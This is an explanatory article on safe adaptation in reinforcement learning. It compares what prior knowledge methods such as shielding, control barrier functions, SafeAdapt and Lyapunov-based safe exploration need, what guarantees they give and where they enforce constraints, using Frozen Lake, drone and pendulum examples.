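# Safe adaptation methods: the prior knowledge they need, the guarantees they give, and where they enforce constraints

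## What is safe adaptation, and how do its methods differ?

Safe adaptation means changing a learned controller for a new task or shifted conditions while a stated safety requirement continues to hold. Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and they operate machines such as robots, drones and vehicles. A controller may become inadequate when, for example, a drone has to carry a load of unknown weight or an operator wants a robot to do a job outside its training. Further training can deal with the change, but the retrained controller has not been tested as the original was.

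The methods that try to prevent a loss of safety differ in three ways. The first is prior safety knowledge, the information about danger or the environment that a method needs before adaptation begins. The second is the guarantee, which is what the designers can prove, if anything, about the adapted controller. The third is the place of enforcement, which is what the constraint restricts. This may be an action, a state, the probabilities of actions, or the parameters of a neural network.

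### States, actions and policies on a frozen lake

*Frozen Lake*, a toy problem from Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments for reinforcement learning, illustrates the vocabulary. It is a grid of sixteen cells. In the map below, S is the start, G is the goal, each O is a hole, and the dots and the x are ice.

```
S  .  .  .
.  O  x  O
.  .  .  O
O  .  .  G
```

The agent is the program that moves across the grid. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are the four moves left, down, right and up. After each move, the environment scores the result with a number called the reward, which is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Falling into a hole ends the run and also scores 0, so the reward includes no penalty for falling. The cell x has holes to its left and right and ice above and below, so two of the four moves from it are safe.

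A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or, more often, to a probability for every action, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. At x, a decent policy might give down a probability of 0.90, up 0.06, and left and right 0.02 each. If engineers sample each move from these probabilities, an agent at x falls into a hole 4 times in 100. If they always take the most probable move, which researchers call greedy deployment, the agent always goes down from x and never falls there.

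The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], which is the average over many runs of the summed rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With γ = 0.99, a six-move route to the goal has a return of about 0.95 and a twenty-move route about 0.83, so training favours short routes, and one of the shortest passes through x.

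All this assumes that the ice is not slippery. By default, Gymnasium makes it slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction or to either side, each with probability 1/3. An agent on x that tries to go up then falls into a hole with probability 2/3. Trying to go left reduces that probability to 1/3, but no move is free of risk. Whether x has a safe move therefore depends on the transition probabilities, which the map does not show.

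*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) recommends reinforcement learning for problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not, such as chess. For problems much larger than the lake, the policy is usually a neural network, whose output depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. Updating the policy means changing θ. In the most common scheme, the training algorithm uses recent runs to estimate a direction g in which a small change to θ would raise the return. It updates the parameters by θ ← θ + η·g, where η is a small step size, and repeats the procedure many times.

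### How an update can undo a safety test

In this example, the lake above is the source task, on which engineers first trained the policy and found it safe. The downstream task, to which they later adapt the policy, is the same grid with the holes in different places. Because the lake is small, a tester can check the source policy completely. The cells that matter are the safety-critical states, where at least one available action can lead directly to an unsafe state. Eight of the eleven cells from which the agent has to move are safety-critical, including x.

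Suppose the new lake has solid ice to the left of x, and the best route goes that way. Training then makes the agent more likely to move left at x, because moving left now earns reward and the return doesn't include the old hole. When the agent goes back to the old lake, it walks into the hole. Its behavior can also change in cells it never visits during the new training, because the same parameters produce the action probabilities for every cell, so an update that changes them at x can change them elsewhere. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

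*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measured the effect on Frozen Lake. It trained ten policies that were all safe on one layout, then trained each further on a second layout without any safety constraint. Every retrained policy solved the second layout. On the first, the share of safe runs fell from 1.00 to 0.10, with a spread that matches one policy staying safe and nine failing. The retrained policies still preferred a safe move in 88 percent of the first layout's safety-critical cells, but one unsafe move along the route is enough to make the agent fall. The network's input included a marker for which layout the agent was on, so the two tasks did not have to conflict.

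The same experiment had a milder result in a second toy environment, where the agent collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones. After unconstrained retraining, every run on the old task was still safe, although the share of safety-critical states in which the agent's preferred move was safe dropped to 0.93. So retraining does not always destroy safety in practice, and results from small grids don't show how often it would in a large system. They do show that good performance on the new task is no evidence about the old one.

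### What a method must know beforehand

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes safe learning as a mapping from prior knowledge and data to a policy. The prior knowledge may concern the dynamics (how the state changes after each action), the safety constraints or the task objective, any of which may be partly unknown. The paper adds that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Data can reduce an uncertainty only if someone has first assumed something about its form.

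For the lake, the most detailed prior knowledge would be a dynamics model, which fully describes what each move does in each cell. An engineer without one might still have an unsafety labelling function, which only marks each pair of cell and move as safe or unsafe. Or the engineer might have a base policy, which has already passed a safety test and from which adaptation can start, along with recordings of its runs. The engineer might also have a way to measure damage, but no description of how it happens.

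Researchers disagree about how much prior knowledge a strong guarantee requires. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hold that guarantees without exceptions need a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and that such methods do not apply where no model exists. Anisimov and colleagues claim a deterministic guarantee from labels alone, for systems with finitely many states and greedy deployment. The two positions are closer than they look, because these labels depend on the system's dynamics. A state-action pair is labelled "unsafe" exactly when the action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. Whoever labels the pairs must know whether each one carries that chance, though this is far less than knowing the full transition probabilities.

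### What a guarantee can promise

A formal guarantee is a proved statement about safety that holds whenever its listed assumptions hold. These guarantees vary greatly in strength. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common ways to write a safety constraint. They differ mostly in whether the limit applies to an average, a probability or every run, and in whether it covers the whole run or each step separately.

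A constraint in expectation limits the average damage across runs. If c(s,a) is the damage from action a in state s, the constraint is E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ for some budget ξ. This constraint is popular partly because its left side has the same mathematical form as the return, so existing algorithms handle it easily. It guarantees little about any single run. A hundred runs with damage 1 each have the same average as ninety-nine harmless runs and one with damage 100. Discounting can weaken the guarantee further, because with γ = 0.9, damage thirty steps into the run counts for about 4 percent of its real size.

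A high-probability guarantee requires that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state during a run be at most ξ. Wachi and colleagues say this form is hard to solve directly, and some designers bound the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead. Keeping that number at or below ξ meets the original requirement as long as visits are not discounted, because the probability of at least one visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits. The substitute is also conservative. If one run in a hundred makes fifty unsafe visits and the rest make none, the probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.01, while the expected number of visits is 0.5.

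The strength of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on whether the probability refers to a step or to a run. Brunke and colleagues define probabilistic safety step by step. A run on the small Frozen Lake may last 100 steps. If the risks at different steps are independent, a 99 percent guarantee at each step ensures only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of completing such a run without a violation. If they are not independent, adding up the risks only shows that the probability of a violation is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

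A deterministic guarantee allows no violation while its assumptions hold. The example policy at x meets this standard under greedy deployment but fails it under sampling, even though the network is the same. Brunke and colleagues use a three-level scale, with deterministic guarantees at the top and probabilistic ones in the middle. The bottom level holds methods that only encourage safety through penalties and methods that limit expected total cost. A proven limit on the average can still allow single runs that harm a person standing next to a robot, which supports a ranking that otherwise seems harsh.

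Guarantees also differ in when they become available. An a priori guarantee covers the adapted policy before anyone runs it, whereas an a posteriori check tests a finished policy. Testing can support a probabilistic claim. A policy that fails in 1 percent of runs would get through 300 independent runs without a failure only about 5 percent of the time, so passing all 300 is decent evidence of a lower failure rate. However, the evidence applies only to the parameter values tested. Engineers must repeat the test after each update, which adds up to a lot of testing for a system that keeps learning.

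*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods that reach a safe policy once training has converged from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. The difference matters for physical robots because, unlike failures in a simulator, their failures during training may cause real damage. Some methods maintain safety during training by projecting the policy back whenever it leaves a set already known to be safe, which requires considerable prior knowledge. Others start with one safe policy and expand the safe set as they gather information. These need less prior knowledge but explore more cautiously. Krasowski and colleagues use the word "provable" more strictly, excluding from their survey any approach that only verifies a policy after learning.

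Finally, a safety guarantee has to be stated for a particular task. Up is a safe move at x on the old lake, but it is fatal if the new lake has a hole above x. Safety on the downstream task matters as soon as the adapted policy runs, and safety on the source task also matters if the system will meet the old conditions again. Safety on one task does not imply safety on the other, and sometimes the two are incompatible. If the new lake had holes above and below x and ice at the sides, no policy that depends only on the agent's position could be safe on both lakes.

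### Where the constraint acts

With a constraint on actions, the network can still output left at x, but a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions at run time, then substitutes up or down. A constraint on states instead limits where the agent may go, for example to an invariant set, which is a set of states that a suitable controller can keep the system inside once it enters.

Other methods constrain the policy itself. Some limit the policy ratio, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under a base policy. If the base policy gives left a probability of 0.02 and the ratio may not exceed 2, the new policy can give left at most 0.04. Others constrain the parameters θ directly, which can keep training away from values at which left would become the preferred move. The choice between constraining the policy and filtering its actions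 affects whether the policy still behaves safely after someone switches the safeguard off. Anisimov and colleagues object to action filters because a filter can hide that the underlying network has lost its safe behavior.

### How the classification developed

Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s, but for a long time they had no common way to classify their methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) provided one. It separates methods that change what the agent optimises, for instance by maximising the worst outcome or adding a constraint, from methods that change how the agent explores. The exploration group includes methods that use prior knowledge, in the form of initial information, demonstrations or advice from a teacher. These methods use it mostly to steer the agent away from danger, and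 later work began to use it as an assumption in proofs.

Brunke and colleagues included control theory, in which researchers usually start from a model and prove properties of it, and classified methods by their level of safety and reliance on data. Other surveys classified methods by the form of the constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one that divided methods that learn without a model by whether their constraints are cumulative, applying to a whole run, or instantaneous, applying at every step. Zhao and colleagues came closest to the three axes, with a table listing each method's guarantee, assumptions and means of enforcement. None of these schemes classifies methods by whether a policy is still safe on an earlier task after moving on to another.

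Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, pursuit of the right objective, and openness to human intervention. Safe adaptation mostly concerns respect for constraints, so a policy can satisfy every constraint and still pursue a goal that its designers did not intend.

### A published comparison of nine methods

In April 2026 Anisimov and colleagues published a table that does include the earlier task. It covers nine methods, including their own, SafeAdapt, which certifies a region of parameter values as safe on the source task and keeps later training inside it. Two others come from research on forgetting. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to parameters that mattered for an earlier task, and Progress & Compress (P&C) transfers knowledge from one network to another. Shielding corrects actions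 at run time, SPoRt limits the policy ratio, and SaGui guides exploration. Held and colleagues limit expected damage, Berkenkamp and colleagues learn a dynamics model, and Zhang and colleagues train in a harmless environment before they move the policy to the dangerous one.

In the table, "safety structure" means the prior knowledge a method needs, and "space" means where it enforces constraints. "Continual learning" indicates whether a method addresses learning a sequence of tasks without losing earlier abilities.

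| Method | Safety structure | Formal guarantee | Space | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | None beyond source-task data | No | Parameters | Yes |
| Shielding | Abstract model of the environment | Yes | Action | No |
| SPoRt | Base policy and scenario-based safety data | Yes | Policy ratio | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Explicit model of the transition dynamics | Yes | Action/state | No |
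| SaGui | Safety guidance or exploration constraints | No | Action | No |
| Held and colleagues | Learned damage model | Yes | Action | No |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Learned dynamics model | Yes | State | No |
| P&C | Transfer mechanism | No | Distillation | Yes |
| SafeAdapt | Unsafety labelling function | Yes | Parameters | Yes |

This table comes from the SafeAdapt paper, and SafeAdapt is the only one of the nine methods with "Yes" for both a formal guarantee and continual learning. That does not make the entries wrong, but the choice of columns favors SafeAdapt. A column for safety on the downstream task would favor it less, because its theorem covers only the source task, whereas SPoRt aims for safety on the downstream task.

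The column for formal guarantees leaves out the most detail. It uses the same "Yes" for SafeAdapt's deterministic certificate, SPoRt's probabilistic bound, and Held and colleagues' limit on expected damage. That last guarantee would be on the lowest level of Brunke's scale. Some cells also fit their headings badly. The table lists a transfer mechanism as knowledge about danger, and it lists distillation, a procedure that trains one network to imitate another, as a place where a constraint acts.

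Other surveys describe some of the work in the table differently. For the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the table lists a learned dynamics model as the prior structure and the state as the place where constraints are enforced. Zhao and colleagues say the method assumes a safe initial policy and dynamics that do not change abruptly between neighbouring states, and that it enforces constraints when optimising the policy. Both descriptions may be accurate about different parts of the method, but the table omits the need for a safe initial policy, so each row needs checking against the original paper.

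## What can be guaranteed when a model of the environment is given?

With a model of the environment, engineers can work out where an action may lead before the agent takes it. If the model covers everything the environment can do, they can guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state during or after training. Shielding is the most direct way to use such a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the field that proves properties of software and hardware.

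### Building a shield

Engineers start with an abstract model of the environment, which lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) suggests leaving out the temperature and the destination. But the model must be conservative, meaning it includes every outcome that is possible in reality.

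The engineers next write the safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, in which G stands for "always" and X for "at the next step". On the frozen lake, the specification is G(not in a hole). More complicated rules can involve time, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A program turns the specification into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the run so far has broken a rule.

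A program then combines the model and the automaton into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses any outcome the model permits, and the agent loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The program solves the game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. In each round, it adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, and it stops when a round adds nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, an invariant set from which the agent can stay safe for ever. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of this region.

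On the dry lake, the search starts with the four holes and adds no other cells, because every ice cell has a move to another ice cell. The winning region therefore contains all the ice and the goal. At x, the cell with holes on both sides, the shield blocks left and right and allows up and down.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation as long as the model is correct, and that it blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would create a risk that no later choice could remove.

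Neither proof depends on the reward or the policy's parameters, so shields are useful for adaptation. If the downstream task changes only the reward, the old shield remains valid and training can change the network freely. If the holes move, the engineers need the new map and must recompute the shield, but the guarantee then covers the new lake from the first training step. Forgetting does not compromise safety on either lake while the matching shield is running.

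### Why a one-step check is not enough

On the dry lake, a much simpler safeguard that checks the next cell and blocks the move if it contains a hole would work just as well. Such a check stops working once the system has momentum.

Suppose a sled moves along a line of cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It is travelling at three cells per step towards a hole five cells ahead. If it keeps its speed, it ends the next step two cells from the hole, so a one-step check approves the move. But on the following step it can slow only to two cells per step, and it falls in. Braking at once would have stopped it after three cells. To prevent this, the state must include speed as well as position. A backward search then marks "two cells from the hole at speed three" as dangerous and blocks the move that leads there. An unsafety labelling function that considers only the next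 step has the same weakness as the one-step check.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 95 litres, the level can reach only 97 after one second, but it could reach 101 after three. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. The combined game for this one tank has 602 states.

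The size of the game limits the method. The backward search takes time proportional to the number of states and moves, but just ten variables with ten values each make ten billion states. Krasowski and colleagues consider the original method suitable only for small discrete state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues, however, report that current shielding methods can handle billions of states, but add that real applications may involve far more.

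### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

Preemptive and post-posed shields can produce different behaviour from the same policy. At x, the example policy moves down with probability 0.90, up with 0.06 and sideways with 0.04. A preemptive shield removes left and right and rescales the remaining probabilities to about 0.94 for down and 0.06 for up. A post-posed shield that replaces each unsafe choice with a random safe one splits the 0.04 evenly, giving 0.92 for down and 0.08 for up. With either shield, the agent never enters a hole on dry ice.

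A post-posed shield is easier to add to an existing system, because it works with a finished policy and needs no change to the learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that can.

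When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the algorithm can penalise the action the agent requested or credit it with the reward earned by the replacement. Crediting it gives the agent no reason to stop requesting unsafe actions. Even with penalties, Alshiekh and colleagues found no guarantee that the final policy would avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

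### When no action is free of risk

An absolute guarantee can make the goal unreachable, as it does on Gymnasium's default ice, where any move can slip sideways. Every action at x risks a fall into a hole, so the first round of the backward search adds x to the dangerous states. The second round adds the cell below x, because each of its four moves can lead to a hole or to x. After five rounds, the search has added seven of the eleven ice cells, leaving only the top row. There the shield permits only the action up. A move off the grid has no effect, so the agent either stays in place or slips sideways along the top row, and never reaches a hole or the goal.

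A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. It needs a model with probabilities, and it permits an action if the agent could still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps below a threshold. Moving left from the cell below x cannot lead into a hole immediately, but the agent slips up to x with probability 1/3, and even the safest actions at x lead into a hole with probability 1/3. The move therefore carries a risk of at least 1/9, or about 0.11, over two steps. A shield with a threshold of 0.10 blocks it, while one with a threshold of 0.15 permits it.

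The threshold does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1, a safe alternative is always available, and the specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. Their shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A stricter shield could track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues say this tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

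They also tested both kinds of shield on simulated drones. In the first test, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which was modeled as trying to cause a collision. With an absolute shield, the delivery drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time it took without one. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

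The second test added wind, which had a 5 percent chance of displacing the drone in each cell. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. With the zero-risk shield, the drone flew all the way round a building and earned less reward. The other two shields let it pass between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. Drones with these two shields also learned faster than the unshielded drone. Both tests used small grids and models that matched the simulated world.

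### Control barrier functions

Robots and vehicles move through continuous states, which a program cannot list one by one. Engineers can divide the space into cells, but they often use a control barrier function instead. This function, h, is positive or zero for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as h approaches zero.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, state the condition for continuous time and with the opposite sign, so that safe states have negative values. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the corresponding condition with h positive in safe states is

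h(next) ≥ (1 − g) · h(now),

where g is a number between 0 and 1. The proof of safety is short. If h starts at h₀ and every step meets the condition, then h is at least (1 − g)ᵏ · h₀ after k steps, and this is never negative if h₀ is not.

Suppose a robot's distance to a wall, h, is 1.0 m, g is 0.2, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. After the next step, the robot must still be at least 0.8 m away, so it may move at most 0.2 m towards the wall, which corresponds to 2 m/s. If the policy requests 5 m/s towards the wall, the filter cuts the speed to 2 m/s. On the next step the limit is 1.6 m/s, then 1.28 m/s, and so on. After ten steps at the limit, the robot is about 11 cm from the wall. A larger g would let it approach faster.

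The filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the requested one. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does in many mechanical systems, finding that closest action is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding h is the hard part, and Krasowski and colleagues note that it is especially difficult when obstacles move.

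The distance to the wall works as a barrier function here only because the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot that can slow down by at most 5 m/s every second needs 2.5 m to stop from 5 m/s. If it is moving toward the wall at that speed from 1.0 m away, a crash is unavoidable even though the distance is still positive. A better choice for h is the distance minus the stopping distance, which is −1.5 m in this case. When a system has momentum, a valid barrier function has to account for future states, as a shield does through its backward search.

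### Three ways to handle an unsafe action

Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning and sorted the methods by what they do about unsafe actions:

- Action replacement substitutes a safe action, which may come from a backup controller or from a random draw among the safe actions.
- Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the requested one, as a barrier-function filter usually does.
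- Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, as a preemptive shield does.

Projection can also use model predictive control, in which the controller uses the model to plan several steps ahead. It looks for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the requested one, and which keeps every predicted state safe and ends in an invariant set. If it finds no such sequence, it follows the rest of the previous plan, which already met these safety conditions.

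The same paper compares the three approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that can move only in a vertical plane. All the safeguards used the same kind of safe set, an invariant set computed from the equations of motion and a bound on outside disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with five combinations of learning algorithm and action type, repeating each configuration ten times. Training took 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor, and 30 test episodes followed.

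The safeguards prevented every violation. Without them, three of the five quadrotor policies had violation rates between 0.94 and 0.96 in the final tests. The table below gives the average quadrotor rewards from Krasowski et al. for three of the combinations, where values closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3 are widely used learning algorithms. "Replacement" here means a random safe action, and the algorithms learned as if the requested action had been executed.

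| Training algorithm | No safeguard | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average, but the ranking depends on the algorithm. Masking was best with TD3, and projection was the best of the three with continuous PPO. With discrete PPO, the unprotected policy had no violations in the final tests and earned more reward than any of the three protected policies, so the safeguards only lowered performance there. These results come from two small tasks, which are limited evidence for a general ranking.

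The practical differences between the methods may matter more. Projection tends to push the system to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step and small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution. The paper advises against projection unless a barrier function or a predictive controller already exists. Masking is easy with a short list of actions, but the paper's version for continuous actions requires the set of safe actions to be a box with the same centre as the full set.

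Penalizing the agent for requesting unsafe actions usually helped. With discrete PPO and projection, the penalty reduced the share of steps on which the safeguard intervened from 46 to 2 percent and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. But TD3 with replacement scored lower with the penalty (−0.21) than without it (−0.19).

### Training in a harmless system

Zhang and colleagues instead train the policy in a harmless system first, then use a model to map it to the dangerous system. They prove that the result is both safe and stable, meaning that the system settles at its target. A simple example, not taken from their paper, shows how a mapping can extend such a proof from one system to another.

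A cart moves along a track with its target at position p = 0 and walls at p = −1 and p = 1, in metres. The policy sets its speed u directly. Now define a new coordinate,

z = ln((1 + p)/(1 − p)).

The new coordinate z is 0 at the target and tends to plus or minus infinity as the cart approaches a wall, so every finite value of z corresponds to a position between the walls. If the engineers set u = v · (1 − p²)/2, where v is the speed requested in the new coordinate, the equation of motion becomes dz/dt = v. This system has no walls, so a policy can explore it without risk of a crash.

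Suppose training in this system produces the policy v = −z, which brings z steadily back to 0. The engineers map it to the real cart as u = −z · (1 − p²)/2. The position p returns to 0 along with z, which proves stability, and the cart never touches a wall because z stays finite, which proves safety. The mapping keeps the cart off the walls by slowing it near them. At p = 0.9, a v of 5 becomes a real speed of less than 0.5 m/s.

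The proof relies on the model when the policy is transferred from one system to the other. The factor (1 − p²)/2 is correct only if the cart moves at the speed the policy sets. The method therefore avoids dangerous exploration but still requires knowledge of the dangerous system's dynamics.

### What happens when the model is wrong

A shield computed from a wrong model can be more dangerous than no shield. Suppose engineers compute a shield for dry ice, but the lake is slippery. The shield's safety proof holds only for dry ice. At x, the shield blocks left and right and permits only up and down, which are twice as likely to end in a hole on slippery ice.

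In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game if the environment does something that the model excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The guarantee no longer covers anything the agent does after that. For a drone that ends up outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback such as landing or taking the safest available action. They also point out that a shield cannot correct a vision system that misidentifies an object.

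With barrier functions, the effect of a model error depends on the kind of error. Suppose the robot is again 1.0 m from the wall, and its policy always requests full speed ahead. If the robot moves 25 percent faster than commanded, it breaks the barrier condition at each step but never reaches the wall, because the error shrinks along with the permitted speed. If the model instead omits a steady push of 0.5 m/s towards the wall, the robot hits the wall on the eighth step, because the push adds 5 cm to every step however slowly the filter makes the robot go.

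If the engineers know that the push can never exceed 0.5 m/s, they can include that limit in the condition. The filter then permits only 1.5 m/s at 1.0 m and makes the robot back away when it is closer than 25 cm. This restores the guarantee for every push up to the limit. The cart with the mapped policy is also vulnerable to unmodelled pushes. Its policy never drives it back towards the target faster than about 0.45 m/s, so a push of 0.5 m/s carries the cart into a wall from any starting point.

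The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues does not test for this kind of failure, because the quadrotor's disturbances came from the same bounded set that was used to compute the safe states. The absence of violations shows that the safeguards work as the theory predicts when its assumptions hold, but not how they behave when the wind is stronger than assumed.

Engineers can guard against errors in the model by making it more pessimistic, but this reduces performance. The slippery lake is an extreme case, and Krasowski and colleagues mention a car that stays safe by standing at the side of the road forever. Engineers can also compare the model with recorded behaviour, which is called conformance checking. This refutes the model if even one recorded event falls outside it, but it can't prove that such an event will never happen.

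Another approach is to check the model against observed transitions while the system runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe two such methods, both by Fulton and Platzer. The later one starts with several candidate models instead of one, and its guarantee requires at least one of them to be correct at all times. This is a weaker assumption than having the right model from the start, but someone still has to include a correct model among the candidates.

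## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics must be learned?

Shields and barrier functions need a model that covers everything the environment can do. Engineers without such a model can fit one to recordings of what happens after each action. A fitted model is accurate near the recorded states and may be badly wrong elsewhere. More data would fix that, but collecting them requires visiting unfamiliar states, which may be dangerous. Most methods for this situation estimate how large the model's error could be and permit only actions that would be safe even with an error of that size.

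### Error estimates from a Gaussian process

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues start from a rough physics-based model and learn only the correction, using a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ for every input. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them, at a rate that depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs at two nearby inputs should be.

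Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is x = 0, and the policy stays the same, so that the next state depends only on x. A common kernel has two settings, and here the initial standard deviation is 0.2 and the length scale, roughly the distance over which outputs stay similar, is 0.5. After one exact measurement at distance d, the standard deviation is

σ = 0.2 · √(1 − exp(−d²/0.25)).

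σ at x = 1.0 is about 0.15 with the measurement at x = 0.55 and about 0.05 with the measurement at x = 0.87.

The accuracy of these values depends on the kernel, which assumes how quickly the system varies with distance. Data alone do not determine how far from a measurement its result is still informative. If the real system varies over distances of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the correct σ in the second case is about 0.18, more than three times the model's estimate.

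### The Lyapunov check

Berkenkamp's group counts a state as safe if the policy will bring the system back to its target from there. The proof uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If the next step reduces v from every state where v is at most c, the system can never leave this set of states, called a level set, because leaving would require v to rise. The system also eventually settles at the target.

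With a learned model, v has to fall even in the worst case that the error estimate allows. Take v = |x| and assume that the true next state is within two standard deviations of the prediction. At x = 1.0, v is 1.0, and the model predicts a next state of 0.8. If σ is 0.05, the next state could be as high as 0.9, so v falls and the check passes. If σ is 0.15, it could be 1.1, so the check fails, although the prediction is the same. (The formal theory asks for a smooth v, and |x| has a kink at zero, but x² gives the same two verdicts.)

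A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and adds a safety margin for the states in between. The margin relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If L_v, L_f and L_π are the constants for v, the dynamics and the policy, and no state is further than τ from a grid point, v must fall at each grid point by more than

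(L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v) · τ.

In the example, L_v = 1, L_f = 1, L_π = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, so the required fall is 0.05 and the worst case of 0.9 still passes. With a coarser grid, τ = 0.05, the required fall is 0.125 and the same state fails. Very close to the target, v is smaller than the required fall, so no state there can pass. Safety there has to come from a starting policy that engineers already trust.

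### How the safe region grows

Learning then proceeds in a loop:

1. The program adjusts the policy and finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes the check.
2. It looks for actions whose worst-case outcome stays inside the level set, and among these picks the one with the most uncertain outcome.
3. The system tries that action, and the program adds the measurement to the Gaussian process.

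An exploratory action does not have to move the system towards the target. If c is 1.0 and the system is at x = 0.5, the program may try an action with a predicted next state of 0.7 and a σ of 0.1, because the worst case is 0.9 and the policy can bring the system back from there. With a σ of 0.2, the worst case is 1.1, which is above c, so the program has to wait for better data.

The shape of the region depends on the Lyapunov function v. With v = |x|, every level set is an interval from −c to c, so one failing state at −0.7 keeps c below 0.7 even if every positive state passes. An unsuitable Lyapunov function can therefore exclude much of the safe region, no matter how much data is collected. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the total energy as a candidate for mechanical systems.

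They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no exploratory action takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, an idealised version of the algorithm also finds everything that an explorer with near-perfect information could prove safe using the same v. This last result does not hold for the version they implemented, but the safety guarantee does. If an update shrinks the safe region, engineers can return to the earlier policy, whose guarantee still holds.

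The guarantee requires the error bounds to hold for all states, actions and rounds of learning at once. For this, the theory multiplies σ by

β = B + 4s · √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s describes the measurement noise, γ measures how much the data could reveal about the unknown part of the dynamics, and B is an assumed limit on how large and irregular that part can be. Since β is never less than B, a cautious choice such as B = 5 would make the check fail at x = 1.0 even with σ = 0.05, because the worst case would be at least 1.05.

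### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp's team tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance upright. The motor is too weak to recover the pendulum once it leans past a certain angle. The rough model had too small a mass and no friction, so the starting policy pushed too weakly and could balance the pendulum only from a small range of states. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was larger and still lay inside the true one. The new policy, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, performed much better than the old one. The pendulum never fell during learning.

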